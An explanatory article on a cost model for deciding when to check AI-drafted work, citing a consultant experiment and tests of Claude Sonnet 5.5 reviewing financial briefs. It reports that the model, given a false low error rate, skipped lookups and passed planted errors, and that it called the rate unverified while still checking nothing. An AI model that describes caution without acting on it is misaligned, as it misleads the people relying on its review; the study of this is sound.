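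Responsibility affects how much of the lost time the analyst considers. Suppose a missed error takes only 30 minutes of her time, and most of the ten hours lost are her manager's. If she considers only her own time, the break-even error rate rises to 5 ÷ 20, or 25 per cent, so a summary with a one in ten chance of error is not worth checking. Holding her responsible for the consequences would give her a reason to check, provided she expects someone to trace the error back to her.

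In this simplified model, a draft has at most one serious error, and the reviewer never "corrects" something that was right. She also finds any error if she looks for long enough, which is doubtful for omissions.

Lijo also compares time with errors in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. On average, each saved 11.5 minutes and made about 0.245 more errors, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have checked little because a mistake would have had little effect on them.

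Lijo tested some of the model's predictions on AI reviewers, so the results do not show how people behave. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures and some with a planted error. It could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check would take 27 minutes and save time on average if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs were wrong.

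When Lijo gave the model the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. Lijo's formula predicts a gradual increase, but in 96 per cent of reviews the model checked either everything or nothing. When Lijo told it that 3 per cent of briefs contained an error and the true figure was 30 per cent, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. It missed errors only when it had not looked up a line that revealed them.

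Telling the model to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3 per cent figure as unverified but checked nothing. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study also did not edit more after warnings about AI, but people and models may ignore a warning for different reasons.

To use the formula, the analyst needs a realistic error rate for her own kind of work, which a chatbot's score on a general test does not provide. Someone has to check a sample of drafts thoroughly and count the errors. Using the example's figures, Lijo calculates that 352 drafts in a row would have to be free of errors before the analyst could be 95 per cent confident that checking was no longer worthwhile. She would have to repeat this check if she used the chatbot for a different kind of report.
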